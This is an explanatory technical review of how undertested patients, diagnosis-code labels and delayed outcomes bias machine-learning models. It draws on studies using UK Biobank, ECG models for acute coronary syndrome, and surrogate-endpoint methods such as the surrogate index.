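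Undertesting sometimes makes a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in the other. Chang and colleagues worked out when this happens, then simulated patients with ten measurements each. They trained models on labels that counted untested patients as healthy and scored the models against each patient's true condition, which they knew because they had generated it.

If two groups have the same mix of measurements and the same relation between measurements and disease, no gap in AUC appears, because the model can't distinguish them. When the groups differed in their mix of measurements, so that one was at higher risk, the gap grew as doctors tested the higher-risk group less often, but it never exceeded 0.01 when they undertested the lower-risk group, even if almost all of that group's cases went undetected. The researchers attribute this difference to the higher-risk group having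 most of the positive cases, so that missing them does more damage to the labels.

Gaps also appeared when the same measurements meant different things in the two groups, as when women and men have different heart attack symptoms. A testing rule that fits one group's symptoms will miss sick people in the other at every level of risk. But if doctors test the sickest people in each group first, missed cases do not change the risk ranking.

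These results assume that the model's inputs include every direct cause of the disease, so they don't account for doctors' private information. Real records may combine both problems.

Chang and colleagues compared testing rates in MIMIC-IV, a widely used database from a Boston hospital, across 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Black patients were significantly less likely to get several common tests, including blood counts, chest X-rays and the blood cultures used in definitions of sepsis. The comparison doesn't adjust for how ill the patients were, so it establishes disparate censorship but not undertesting. Establishing undertesting would require knowing the condition of the patients who weren't tested.

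### A blood test for everyone

UK Biobank, a research project, makes that possible for a few conditions. It enrolled 502,367 people between 2006 and 2010 and tested their blood as part of the study, whether or not a doctor would have ordered a test. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared the blood results with primary-care records for the 186,449 participants whose records covered at least the year before enrollment.

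The study covered three conditions. For diabetes, the disease range began at an HbA1c of 48 mmol/mol. For chronic kidney disease, two separate estimates of how fast the kidneys filter blood both had to be below 60 mL/min/1.73 m². For anemia, hemoglobin had to be below 12 g/dL in women or 13 g/dL in men. A participant counted as "unrecorded" if they had no earlier diagnosis, had no relevant prescription and had not reported the condition at enrollment.

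| Condition | Participants in disease range | Unrecorded at enrollment | Of those, recorded within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 6,663 | 1,245 (19%) | 81% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 1,967 | 628 (32%) | 55% |
| Anemia | 7,600 | 4,694 (62%) | 31% |

A lack of tests can't explain all of the delay. Between 85% and 97% of the unrecorded participants, depending on the condition, had the same kind of test again in primary care during follow-up. Within a year of a first abnormal result there, 81% of those with diabetes-range values had a diagnosis or prescription on record, compared with only 37% of the kidney group and 38% of the anemia group. A label taken from diagnosis codes therefore depends on both the decision to test the patient and the decision to record the result as a disease.

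Jeong and colleagues could also predict which participants with diabetes-range blood sugar already had a recorded diagnosis, using information such as age and recent contact with doctors. Among the tenth with the lowest predicted chance, 20% had one, compared with 98% of the highest tenth. Part of this pattern must arise because a diagnosis leads to more appointments and tests.

The differences between groups did not follow the pattern in the Boston data. Among participants with unrecorded anemia, 44% of non-white participants had it recorded within five years, compared with 30% of white participants. The figure was 36% in the most deprived fifth of participants and 25% in the least deprived. Differences in hemoglobin levels did not explain either gap. For diabetes, recording was slower for non-white participants in the adjusted comparison, but the difference was no longer statistically significant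 once the researchers allowed for severity. A developer therefore can't safely infer from one condition which group's illnesses will be missing from the records for another.

### What training on diagnoses costs

Jeong and colleagues then measured how these gaps affect models used for case finding, which means choosing which undiagnosed people to test. They used gradient boosting, a method that adds together many small decision trees, and gave each model the same information from participants' records before enrollment. The inputs did not include the blood results from enrollment. They trained one model to predict whether a participant already had a record of the condition, and another to predict whether a participant without such a record had blood results in the disease range.

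They tried both models on unrecorded participants outside the training data, "tested" the 10% with the highest scores, and counted how many had disease-range values.

| Condition | Cases per 1,000 tests, trained on records | Cases per 1,000 tests, trained on blood results | Shortfall | Tests per case: blood results / records / random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 15.2 | 20.5 | 26% | 49 / 66 / 133 |
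| Chronic kidney disease | 13.2 | 17.1 | 23% | 58 / 76 / 269 |
| Anemia | 64.7 | 91.6 | 29% | 11 / 15 / 33 |

Recorded diagnoses were still a useful label. For anemia, the model trained on them needed 15 tests to find a case, compared with 33 for random testing. But training on blood results cut the number to 11.

Missing diagnoses explain only part of the 23–29% shortfall. The model trained on records was also trained on all participants, including people with long-standing, treated disease, while the other was trained only on people with no recorded diagnosis, like those it would later rank. To separate the effect of missing diagnoses from that of the different training groups, the researchers trained a third model on all participants and counted anyone with either a record or a disease-range result as positive. The model trained on records alone found 8–20% fewer cases than this third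 model.

Logistic regression, a simpler method, gave similar shortfalls of 22% for diabetes and 21% for anemia. It showed no shortfall for kidney disease at first, apparently because the model trained on blood results had only about 500 positive cases and too many sparse inputs. After the researchers removed the inputs that counted individual medical codes, the shortfall was 17%.

The choice of label also changed who got tested. For anemia, training on blood results raised the share of cases found from 12% to 23% among men and from 25% to 43% among people under 55. For diabetes, the whole gain came from non-white participants, among whom the share found rose from 32% to 89%. The model did this by selecting 74% of unrecorded non-white participants for testing, up from 26%. About 3% of those it selected had diabetes-range values, barely more than the 2.6% among unrecorded non-white participants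 overall, so within this group it did little better than testing people at random. It had mainly learned that the group's rate was higher than the 0.7% among white participants. Some of that difference may not reflect diabetes, since HbA1c can be higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar.

### Why later diagnoses favored the wrong anemia model

Most hospitals don't have blood results for everyone, so a developer might instead predict whom doctors will later diagnose. Jeong and colleagues also trained a model to do this, predicting which participants with no record of anemia would get a diagnosis or relevant prescription within five years. They then scored all the anemia models in two ways.

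| What the anemia model was trained to predict | AUC for anemia-range blood at enrollment | AUC for a record within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Anemia-range blood at enrollment | 0.710 | 0.634 |
| Anemia-range blood or an existing record | 0.678 | 0.648 |
| An existing record | 0.655 | 0.642 |
| A new record within five years | 0.628 | 0.696 |

The model that was best at finding people with anemia-range blood ranked last when the models were tested against later diagnoses. A developer who had only the diagnosis results would have chosen the model that was worst at finding these people, because it ranked first on diagnoses.

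The two columns disagree because they mostly concern different people. Only 31% of the participants with unrecorded anemia got a record within five years, so scoring against later records treats most of the others as healthy and penalizes a model for ranking them highly. About 85% of the people who did get a first record of anemia in those five years had normal hemoglobin at enrollment. They became anemic later, or at least had a later result that led a doctor to record anemia. Records also came sooner for people who had a blood count in the year before enrollment, so a model can score better by identifying people who see doctors often.

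Using later diagnoses in place of blood results did little harm for diabetes. Doctors recorded 81% of the missed cases within five years, and the models trained on later records and on blood results were about equally good at finding disease-range values, with AUCs of 0.677 and 0.680. Kidney disease showed a smaller version of the reversal seen in anemia. The anemia model that best predicted later diagnoses was the wrong choice for finding people who were already anemic, but it would be reasonable for forecasting diagnoses, for instance to plan clinic appointments.

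### What one blood test cannot show

The blood results are a better label for this purpose than the records, but they are still a proxy. Diagnosing chronic kidney disease, for example, requires evidence that poor kidney function has lasted, which one sample can't provide. Some participants gave blood again in 2012–2013. Among those whose first result was in the disease range and who still had no recorded diagnosis, the second result was also in that range for 10 of 23 people in the diabetes group, 43 of 61 in the kidney group and 117 of 452 in the anemia group. These shares probably understate how often abnormal results last, because people whose condition persisted were more likely to be diagnosed and so drop out of the comparison. Even so, many of the anemia "cases" may have been temporary.

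Doctors may also have seen a slightly low result and reasonably decided that it did not need a diagnosis. Half of the participants with unrecorded anemia were within about 0.4 g/dL of the threshold. The chance of a record within five years rose from 23% for those less than 0.5 g/dL below the threshold to 54% for those at least 2 g/dL below it, as one would expect if doctors were using their judgment. But nearly half of the most severe group still had no record after five years.

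The difference between the models grew when only clearly abnormal results counted as cases. It should have shrunk if borderline results and temporary dips were the main reason for it. With a hemoglobin threshold of 11 g/dL for everyone, the model trained on records found 48% fewer cases than the model trained on blood results, up from 29%. With a stricter threshold for diabetes, the shortfall rose from 26% to 32%.

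A low hemoglobin result also does not show the cause of the anemia, which matters for treatment. Most of the unrecorded cases lacked the small red blood cells typical of iron deficiency. Jeong and colleagues could not estimate how much patients would gain if a model found these cases, because that depends on how well treatment works for people with unrecorded illness. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and less deprived than the British population, so the shares of missed disease may differ elsewhere.

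## Restricting the target to what the model's inputs can show

UK Biobank could test the blood of everyone it enrolled, but no hospital will put a catheter into the coronary arteries of every patient with chest pain. A developer who can't get labels for untested patients can still choose which part of a disease to predict. Schubert and colleagues argue that this choice should depend on what the model's inputs can show. Some coronary disease changes the ECG, the tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and some leaves it looking normal. If the target includes disease that leaves the ECG looking normal, and doctors find those cases through symptoms or blood tests, a model trained on tested patients can learn that a normal ECG is a sign of disease, when it should simply give uncertain predictions for cases it can't detect.

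### How undetectable disease comes to look predictable

Schubert and colleagues split the target into two parts. $Y_R$ is disease that is recoverable from the ECG, $Y_U$ is disease that is not, and a patient with either one counts as positive:

$$Y = Y_R \lor Y_U.$$

In the simplest case, the risk of recoverable disease, $p_R(x)$, depends on the ECG $x$, while the risk of unrecoverable disease, $\pi_U$, is the same for every ECG. Across all patients, then, the ECG carries no information about $Y_U$.

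Among tested patients it does. Let $a(x)$ be the share of patients with ECG $x$ and unrecoverable disease whom doctors test, and let $b(x)$ be the share they test among patients with the same ECG but without that disease. By Bayes' rule, the share of tested patients with ECG $x$ who have unrecoverable disease is

$$\frac{\pi_U\,a(x)}{\pi_U\,a(x)+(1-\pi_U)\,b(x)}.$$

For untested patients, $1-a(x)$ and $1-b(x)$ replace $a(x)$ and $b(x)$. If doctors act on symptoms that accompany the disease, $a(x)$ is larger than $b(x)$. Unrecoverable disease is then more common among tested patients than in the population, and less common among untested patients.

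The size of this effect among tested patients depends on the ratio of $a(x)$ to $b(x)$. Doctors rarely test a patient with a normal ECG unless something else worries them, so $b(x)$ is small and the ratio is large. They test most patients with an alarming ECG whatever the symptoms, so the ratio is close to 1. Unrecoverable disease is therefore most concentrated among tested patients with normal ECGs. Statisticians call this collider bias. The ECG and the symptoms both influence testing, so looking only at tested patients creates a link between them that doesn't exist in the population.

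Suppose that 10% of patients have undetectable disease, whatever their ECG shows. Among patients with a normal ECG, the risk of detectable disease is 5%, and doctors test 80% of those with undetectable disease and 10% of the others. Among patients with an abnormal ECG, the risk of detectable disease is 25%, and doctors test 90% of those with undetectable disease and 80% of the others.

| Out of 1,000 patients with each kind of ECG | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
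|---|---|---|
| Tested, with undetectable disease | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Tested, without it | 90 of 900 | 720 of 900 |
| Undetectable disease among the tested | 47% | 11% |
| Undetectable disease among the untested | 2% | 5% |
| Total risk among the tested | 52% | 36% |
| Total risk among the untested | 7% | 30% |

The totals use the paper's approximation, which adds the detectable and undetectable risks. This assumes that no patient has both kinds of disease and that testing doesn't affect the detectable risk. If we drop the second assumption and suppose that doctors test people with detectable disease as often as healthy people with the same ECG, the totals are 50% and 36% among the tested and 8% and 32% among the untested, which doesn't change the conclusion.

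A model that learned the tested patients' risks perfectly would rank patients with a normal ECG as higher risk than those with an abnormal one, the reverse of the correct order for untested patients. In general, this happens when the gap in undetectable disease among tested patients is wider than the gap in detectable risk. In the example, these gaps are 36 percentage points (47% minus 11%) and 20 points (25% minus 5%). More data from tested patients would reinforce the wrong order.

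A model trained on detectable disease alone would predict 5% for the normal ECG and 25% for the abnormal one. Both figures underestimate total risk, but they are in the right order.

### A simulation with two dials

Schubert and colleagues tested the argument on simulated patients, each with an ECG score between 0 and 1. Among patients without undetectable disease, the chance of detectable disease rose with this score from 5% to 35%. A clinical sign that the model couldn't use was present in 90% of patients with undetectable disease and 10% of the others. Under the most selective policy, doctors tested 90% of patients with the sign and between 5% and 90% of those without it, depending on their ECG score. The researchers blended this policy with random testing of half the patients and varied the share of cases that were undetectable. They calculated the ideal scores from the known probabilities,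 so poor model fitting can't explain the results.

With 70% of cases undetectable, the ideal score for the whole disease had an AUC above 0.5 among untested patients until the mix of random and selective testing was about 60% selective. Its AUC fell to 0.38 when testing was fully selective. Under fully selective testing, the AUC dropped below 0.5 once undetectable cases made up about 35–40% of the total. Neither selective testing nor undetectable disease pushed it below 0.5 on its own. The AUC of the score for detectable disease alone stayed above 0.5 throughout.

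Those thresholds may not apply in a real hospital. The simulation's settings imply that about 45% of patients are ill when 70% of cases are undetectable, and nearly 30% at the point where the ranking reverses. Ji, Riek and colleagues (2026), in *Novel machine learning fusion architectures integrating electrocardiogram representations*, studied 7,397 ambulance patients with chest pain, and only 15.5% had the kind of heart disease in question. The worked example reverses with fewer cases than the simulation because its testing rates for normal ECGs differ so sharply.

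### ECG models trained on different parts of a diagnosis

The disease in question is acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association divide it into three conditions in their *2025 ACC AHA Guideline for Management of ACS*. In unstable angina, the loss of flow is temporary and blood tests show no significant death of heart muscle. The other two are heart attacks, or infarctions, called STEMI if the ST segment of the electrocardiogram is persistently raised and NSTEMI if it is not. Schubert and colleagues also used a newer category, occlusion infarction, a heart attack caused by a completely or almost completely blocked artery.

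Zhang and Shen (2026) review several reasons an ECG can miss a shortage of blood to the heart muscle in *Clinical characteristics and diagnostic challenges of non-ST-segment elevation acute coronary syndrome patients*. The affected area may be small or in a part of the heart that the standard electrodes cover poorly. The shortage may have ended before anyone recorded the ECG, or other vessels may be supplying the muscle. Only about 1–8% of patients with confirmed unstable angina or NSTEMI have a completely normal ECG at first, but many others have changes that could mean several things. The clean split between $Y_R$ and $Y_U$ is an idealization because real cases differ in how much the ECG shows.

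In *ACS-BenchWork*, Schubert and Obermeyer objected that existing public datasets recorded only whether cardiologists had seen the classic warning signs on each ECG. They released a dataset that instead records whether catheterization found a treatable blockage. Catheterization results are an attractive label for an ECG model because they are closer to the outcome of interest, but only catheterized patients have them.

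For the new study, Schubert and colleagues used emergency visits to a US teaching hospital. Patients had a catheterization within ten days in 2,437 visits, and neither a catheterization nor a stress test in 65,854. The researchers further trained three ECG networks, which others had already trained on large collections of tracings, to predict revascularization (a stent or bypass operation) among the catheterized patients. These are the models whose AUCs for serious cardiac events were only 0.381–0.478 among untested patients. They also ranked untested patients' risk of death in the wrong order, with AUCs of 0.387–0.442.

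To isolate the effect of the target, the researchers used a public dataset of patients from a hospital in Chongqing, China, who had all undergone angiography (X-ray imaging of the arteries during catheterization). They trained models on the same ECGs with the same procedure, changing only the diagnosis each model predicted, and then applied them to the US patients without further training.

| Target in Chongqing | AUC for that target, other Chongqing patients | AUC for revascularization, catheterized US patients | AUC for 30-day events, untested US patients | AUC for 30-day death, untested US patients |
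|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.687 | 0.517 | 0.523 |
| Occlusion infarction | 0.866 | 0.636 | 0.709 | 0.682 |
| STEMI | 0.908 | 0.638 | 0.693 | 0.676 |
| NSTEMI | 0.737 | 0.626 | 0.680 | 0.654 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.486 | 0.310 | 0.332 |

A developer with results only for catheterized patients would have chosen the broad diagnosis, because it best predicted revascularization. Among untested patients, it was barely better than guessing, while the three infarction targets had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709. The unstable angina model ranked untested patients backward. Of the tenth with the lowest scores, 34.3% had a serious cardiac event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest. For the occlusion model, the rate rose from 2.7% in the lowest tenth to 30.5% in the highest.

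The broad model's AUC was 0.517, close to chance, yet untested patients with its highest and lowest predictions had more events than those in the middle. Schubert and colleagues conclude that the model had learned two opposing patterns, one from infarctions that show on the ECG and one from patients whom doctors tested despite a reassuring ECG. The makeup of the label supports this conclusion, since unstable angina accounted for 70% of the positive cases in the Chongqing training data, the same share that undetectable cases made up in the first simulation.

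The researchers had grouped NSTEMI with unstable angina as potentially hard to detect, but the NSTEMI model was nearly as good as the STEMI model. One reason may be that a quarter to a third of NSTEMI patients have a blocked artery, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*. The review adds that the ECG often contains signs of the blockage that standard reading rules miss. In one set of studies it describes, a model detected occlusions at two outside sites with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for clinicians. So a developer can't assume that a model will be unable to detect a condition from the ECG just because cardiologists struggle to see it there.

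Accuracy among tested patients is also an unreliable guide to recoverability. By the derivation, selective testing makes a condition look predictable even when the ECG does not reveal it. The unstable angina model's modest AUC of 0.618 for its own label could therefore arise even if the ECG did not reveal unstable angina.

### Other explanations for the reversal

The result for unstable angina may have a simpler cause. In the Chongqing training data, the numbers of STEMI, NSTEMI and unstable angina cases add up to the number of acute coronary syndromes, so nobody had two of these labels, and the unstable angina model counted every infarction as a negative case. Even if doctors had tested patients at random, the model would have learned to give low scores to ECGs with signs of infarction, and patients with those signs tend to do badly. Even among catheterized patients, its scores were inversely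 related to 30-day events, with an AUC of 0.402. A cleaner test would compare patients who had unstable angina only with patients who had no infarction. *Development and evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram prediction model* comes close by comparing each disease with normal ECGs, though it treats its unstable angina results as exploratory because an ECG alone isn't enough to make that diagnosis.

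The broad diagnosis avoids this problem because it counts infarctions as positive. Its poor performance among untested patients is therefore better evidence for the mechanism than the more striking 0.310.

Serious events within 30 days are also an imperfect substitute for missed disease. Some patients with a missed blockage have no event that soon, and others have an event for another reason. Some untested patients had a heart attack that doctors recognized at the time. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) found that among untested emergency visits to a large urban hospital, 2.97% had a heart attack recorded by the doctor and 6.88% had a positive test for troponin, a protein that dying heart muscle releases into the blood. They inferred that these patients were probably too frail or ill for an invasive procedure and excluded them.

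After these exclusions, 1.25% of Mullainathan and Obermeyer's untested patients had an adverse cardiac event within 30 days, compared with 12.7% in Schubert and colleagues' data. Several things could explain the tenfold gap. For example, Mullainathan and Obermeyer also excluded patients aged 80 or older and those with serious conditions such as metastatic cancer, and most of their untested patients had no ECG. But many of the events the ECG models ranked may also have been in patients with known heart disease. If so, the models would still have misjudged who was in danger, which is different from misjudging whose disease doctors had overlooked.

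Event records are also incomplete. Mullainathan and Obermeyer could not see events treated elsewhere, such as at an unaffiliated hospital two blocks from the one they studied. Their data on deaths were more complete because they came from Social Security records. In the ECG study, the pattern for deaths also closely matched the pattern for all events, so missing records are unlikely to explain the reversal. But deaths can have any cause, and a patient dying of something else may well have an abnormal ECG.

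The two hospitals also differ in their patients and in how doctors decide whom to test. This makes it risky to compare the models trained on revascularization in the US with the infarction models trained in Chongqing. The comparison among the Chongqing models is fairer, because they were trained on the same ECGs with the same procedure and tested on the same US patients.

All the Chongqing labels came from patients who had angiography, so the infarction targets were labeled just as selectively as the broad diagnosis. Their success is therefore evidence for narrowing a target, not about the value of observing the target in everyone. Selection probably affected the infarction targets less because doctors often send patients with infarction for angiography because of the ECG, which the model also has. This is clearest for STEMI, which doctors define partly by the ECG.

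A broad diagnosis can also work well under other conditions. Ji and colleagues' best model had an AUC of 0.878 for any acute coronary syndrome and 0.961 for occlusion infarction. Patients in their study could be labeled positive from symptoms plus a troponin test or heart imaging, without angiography. Occlusions made up 46% of their cases, compared with about 13% in Chongqing, so the broad label contained more disease that an ECG can show. The AUCs come from different patients and outcomes, so comparing them doesn't show how much each difference mattered.

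### Giving the model more of what the doctor knows

A developer can add inputs until more of the disease becomes recoverable, instead of narrowing the target. In the worked example, suppose that doctors rely on a symptom present in 90% of patients with undetectable disease and 10% of the others. Among 1,000 patients, 180 have the symptom, and half of these have the disease. Of the 820 without the symptom, 10 (about 1.2%) have the disease. If doctors use only the ECG and the symptom to decide whom to test, and test some patients with each combination of the two, labels are missing at random given those inputs, and a model that receives both can learn the right risks from tested patients.

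An added input must carry information about the condition the model is meant to predict. Doctors diagnose acute coronary syndrome from a patient's history and symptoms, the ECG and troponin. Adding troponin should help a model find NSTEMI, but it would not reveal unstable angina, which by definition causes no significant rise in troponin. To find unstable angina, the model would need a good record of the patient's symptoms. Doctors' notes often leave out part of what the doctor saw, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer could not use them for prediction because doctors sometimes finish them days after the visit.

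Their own model shows how much a missing input can matter. It used 16,381 variables from patients' earlier records but not the ECG, which only the doctor had. Among patients with the same predicted risk, those with a raised ST segment on the ECG were 5.3 percentage points more likely to be tested and, if tested, 15.5 points more likely to have a blockage that led to treatment. If the model's predictions for untested patients were right, doctors were missing about 90% of heart attacks, which the researchers took as a sign that the model was overestimating risk. Adding the ECG lowered the predicted risk for 97.6% of the patients who had one.

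The records-based model, however, did not reverse the ranking. Among the untested patients with the highest predicted risk, 9.16% had an adverse event within 30 days, about seven times the average for untested patients. Unlike the ECG models, it used a wide range of inputs, and the researchers had trained part of it on adverse events among untested patients. A model trained on selective labels can therefore overstate risk but still rank patients usefully.

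Adding an input can also shrink the group of patients a model can be used on. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer tested their model, only 29.8% of the patients in the test had been given an ECG in the emergency department, and about 14% of patients overall had a troponin test. Doctors order both tests partly because they suspect a heart problem, so a model that requires them can't help find patients whom nobody suspected of having one, unless the hospital starts testing everyone. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore kept the ECG out of their main model and used it only to measure how much information the doctors had that the model lacked.

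### The cases a narrower target leaves out

A developer who narrows the target does not need to know why doctors tested each patient, as they would if they reweighted the tested patients to resemble the untested. But narrowing requires labels that distinguish one kind of disease from another, which the Chongqing dataset had. A record of revascularization alone does not make that distinction, because doctors may use a stent to treat either an obvious infarction or unstable angina.

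A narrower target also changes what a low score means. A patient with a low score from the occlusion model may still have unstable angina, and the American guideline warns that patients can progress rapidly from one of these conditions to another. A hospital could reasonably use the model to find untested patients who need urgent attention, but using it to send people home would be much riskier.

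Schubert and colleagues suggest that breast cancer screening could face the same problem, though they did not test this. Ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, often appears on a mammogram as tiny specks of calcium. Invasive lobular carcinoma can be invisible on a mammogram, and doctors may find it through other imaging or a physical exam. A model trained on all biopsy-confirmed cancers would therefore learn from some mammograms that showed the disease and others from women whose doctors ordered a biopsy for reasons that were not in the image. The researchers suggest either restricting an image-only model to cancers with clear signs on a mammogram or adding clinical information.

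Restricting the target could make the model more reliable but cause it to miss some of the more dangerous cancers. Lobular carcinoma, unlike ductal carcinoma in situ, has already spread into the surrounding breast tissue, so a clinic using the model would still need another way to find it.

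## Early measurements used in place of late outcomes

Some outcomes become known in every case, but too late to train a model on. A lender waits months or years to learn whether a borrower repays, and someone who rates a chatbot's advice immediately can't yet know how it will turn out. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait between a decision and its label the "blind period." It lasts days or weeks for card fraud, until customers report charges they didn't make, and can last years in medicine.

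Training on older cases avoids waiting for outcomes, but the link between the inputs and the outcome may have changed. Solozobov introduced artificial changes into a dataset of about 590,000 transactions and monitored it without using the fraud labels. The monitoring detected the changes that affected the inputs but missed the one that altered only their relation to fraud. Fraudsters cause such changes on purpose when they imitate ordinary customers.

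Designers often use an earlier measurement instead.

### Surrogate endpoints and the arrhythmia trial

Cancer researchers often measure whether a drug shrinks tumors, because waiting to see who survives would take years. Medical researchers call an early measurement of this kind a surrogate endpoint. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for relying on one, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, build on. Let $T$ be the treatment, $M$ the early measurement, $Y^*$ the late outcome and $X$ what researchers knew about each person beforehand. The condition is

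$$P(Y^* \mid M, T, X) = P(Y^* \mid M, X).$$

For an early measurement (a surrogate) to replace a late outcome, the treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogate. If tumor shrinkage is the surrogate for survival, two similar patients whose tumors shrank by the same amount must have the same chance of survival, even if only one took the drug. This condition fails if the drug also damages the heart, because the damage affects survival without affecting the tumor.

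A measurement can predict the outcome well and still fail this condition. After a heart attack, people with frequent premature heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes a trial that tested whether suppressing those beats with drugs would improve survival. The trial enrolled only patients for whom one of the drugs had already worked by the surrogate measure, suppression of the beats, and then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

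After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to a Journal Watch summary of the final report. Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The drugs must have affected survival in some way that the count of premature beats did not capture.

Prentice's condition can fail even if a treatment works entirely through the surrogate. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives a small example with a hidden trait $U$ that affects both measurements:

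$$M = T + U, \qquad Y^* = M + U.$$

Suppose $M$ is how much subscribers watch a streaming service, $U$ is how much they like it, and $Y^* = M + U$ is how long they stay. In old records, before any treatment, $M$ equals $U$, so $Y^*$ is always twice $M$. A forecast based on those records would predict that a treatment that raises $M$ by 1 will raise $Y^*$ by 2. But the treatment doesn't make anyone like the service more, so $Y^*$ will rise by only 1. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a hidden cause like $U$ can even reverse the sign of the effect, so that a change increases engagement but reduces the number of customers who stay. Statisticians call such a reversal the surrogate paradox.

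### Combining several early measurements

Athey and colleagues reduce the risk by using many early measurements at once. Their method needs two datasets. One is an experiment in which researchers know who got the treatment and what the early measurements were, but not the late outcome. The other is a set of older records with the early measurements and the late outcome. From the records, the researchers estimate the surrogate index,

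$$m(M, X) = E[Y^* \mid M, X],$$

which is a forecast of the late outcome. They then apply it to everyone in the experiment and compare the average forecast for treated and untreated people.

For example, a school district may want to know whether smaller classes will raise graduation rates. Suppose that in past records, each extra point in mathematics goes with a chance of graduating that is 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a chance that is 0.3 percentage points higher. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, the forecast increase in the graduation rate is $0.5 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 2 = 2.6$ percentage points.

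This forecast is right only under three assumptions. Treatment must be random, or at least unrelated to other influences on the outcome once researchers account for $X$. Prentice's condition must hold for the early measurements taken together. The early measurements must also predict the late outcome in the experiment just as they do in the records, an assumption Athey and colleagues call comparability. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that the last two assumptions both require the link between early and late outcomes to stay the same. Researchers can't test either assumption with these two datasets, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

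Adding measurements makes Prentice's condition more plausible. A company that judges advertisements by clicks will overrate clickbait, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. An index that combines clicks with time spent on the seller's website will partly distinguish these people from interested customers.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program for welfare recipients in California, where nine years of results were already available. They treated the late outcomes in one county, Riverside, as unknown and built the index from three other places. The program raised average employment in Riverside by 11.7 percentage points over the first six quarters, but the gains later faded, and the average effect over the nine years was 6.4 points. Using the early effect as the estimate, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls an "autosurrogate,"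 would therefore have given nearly twice the true figure. The index gave 6.1 points using the same six quarters, but only 1.1 points using the first quarter alone.

With the hidden data restored, Athey and colleagues could test the assumptions. Prentice's condition looked reasonable after six quarters, but comparability did not: employment in Riverside was about 1.1 percentage points lower than the early measurements would have predicted elsewhere. A gap of the same size for everyone cancels out when researchers compare treated with untreated people, which may be why the estimate was still close. Without assuming Prentice's condition, however, the data were consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. They recommend building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that researchers don't have to rely on the assumptions anew in each study.

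*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports a larger test, based on 200 experiments in which Netflix compared versions of its service. It compared the decisions Netflix would have made using an index and two weeks of data with those based on two months of results. Of the changes Netflix would have launched using the index, 79% also had a significant benefit at two months. But it would have launched only 65% of all the changes that had such a benefit. Netflix would have needed about 53% more short experiments to get the same gains, which may be worthwhile when each takes a quarter of the time.

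### Where the estimates break down

Chen compared seven ways of estimating a late effect in eleven kinds of simulated experiment. In most of the experiments, every participant has an early measurement but only some have a late outcome, as when people join an online experiment over several weeks. Three of the methods show the main pattern. The simplest uses only the late outcomes observed so far. The surrogate index relies on forecasts of everyone's late outcome, based on the early measurement. PPI++ also uses these forecasts but corrects them with the observed late outcomes.

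The table gives the share of simulated experiments in which each method's 95% confidence interval contained the true effect. That share should be about 95%. Each experiment had 10,000 participants, and the late outcome was available for 20% of them unless the table gives another figure.

| Simulated experiment | Available late outcomes only | Surrogate index | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole effect passes through the early measurement | 94.9% | 95.6% | 95.0% |
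| 20% of the effect bypasses it | 95.8% | 68.2% | 95.5% |
| 40% of the effect bypasses it | 95.8% | 2.1% | 95.7% |
| Early measurement affects the outcome in only some people (10% available) | 94.2% | 40.6% | 94.4% |
| Index built before the early–late link became stronger | 95.2% | 30.9% | 95.2% |
| Kinds of people joining change over time | 78.5% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| Treatment effect grows over time | 67.5% | 0.0% | 56.8% |

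When the index's assumptions held, it reduced the typical error by about two thirds compared with using only the available late outcomes. PPI++ reduced it by a little less than 30%. In an experiment where all outcomes had arrived after six weeks, a valid index reached the same precision in two and a half weeks, while PPI++ took about five and a half.

In the last two rows of the table, the available outcomes came from the people who joined earliest, as they would in practice. The index still worked when the kinds of people joining changed, because the link between early and late outcomes stayed the same. No method could work when the treatment effect grew over time in a way the early measurement did not show, because data from the earliest participants contained too little information about later participants.

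The index can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Imagine a drug that slightly raises blood pressure, which is harmful, but protects the heart in another way. In Chen's version, the treatment raises the early measurement by 0.3, each unit of that measurement lowers the outcome by 0.3, and the treatment adds 0.5 to the outcome directly. The true effect is

$$0.3 \times (-0.3) + 0.5 = 0.41.$$

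The index includes only the part of the effect that passes through the early measurement, which is $0.3 \times (-0.3) = -0.09$. It therefore makes a helpful treatment look harmful, and in the simulations its confidence interval never contained the true effect. In the arrhythmia trial, by contrast, the surrogate made harmful drugs look helpful.

Chen's check flags an experiment when the estimates from the index and PPI++ differ by more than chance would explain. It flagged every experiment with this error but caught smaller errors less often. When 20% of the effect bypassed the early measurement, it flagged only 13.6% of experiments, even though the index's interval missed the true effect about a third of the time.

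The check can miss an unreliable index even in larger experiments. With 10,000 participants, the index was unreliable but usually passed the check when 9% to 37% of the effect bypassed the early measurement. With 100,000 participants, the range was 3% to 16%. More data makes the check more sensitive, but it also narrows the index's confidence interval, so a smaller bias can make the interval miss the true effect.

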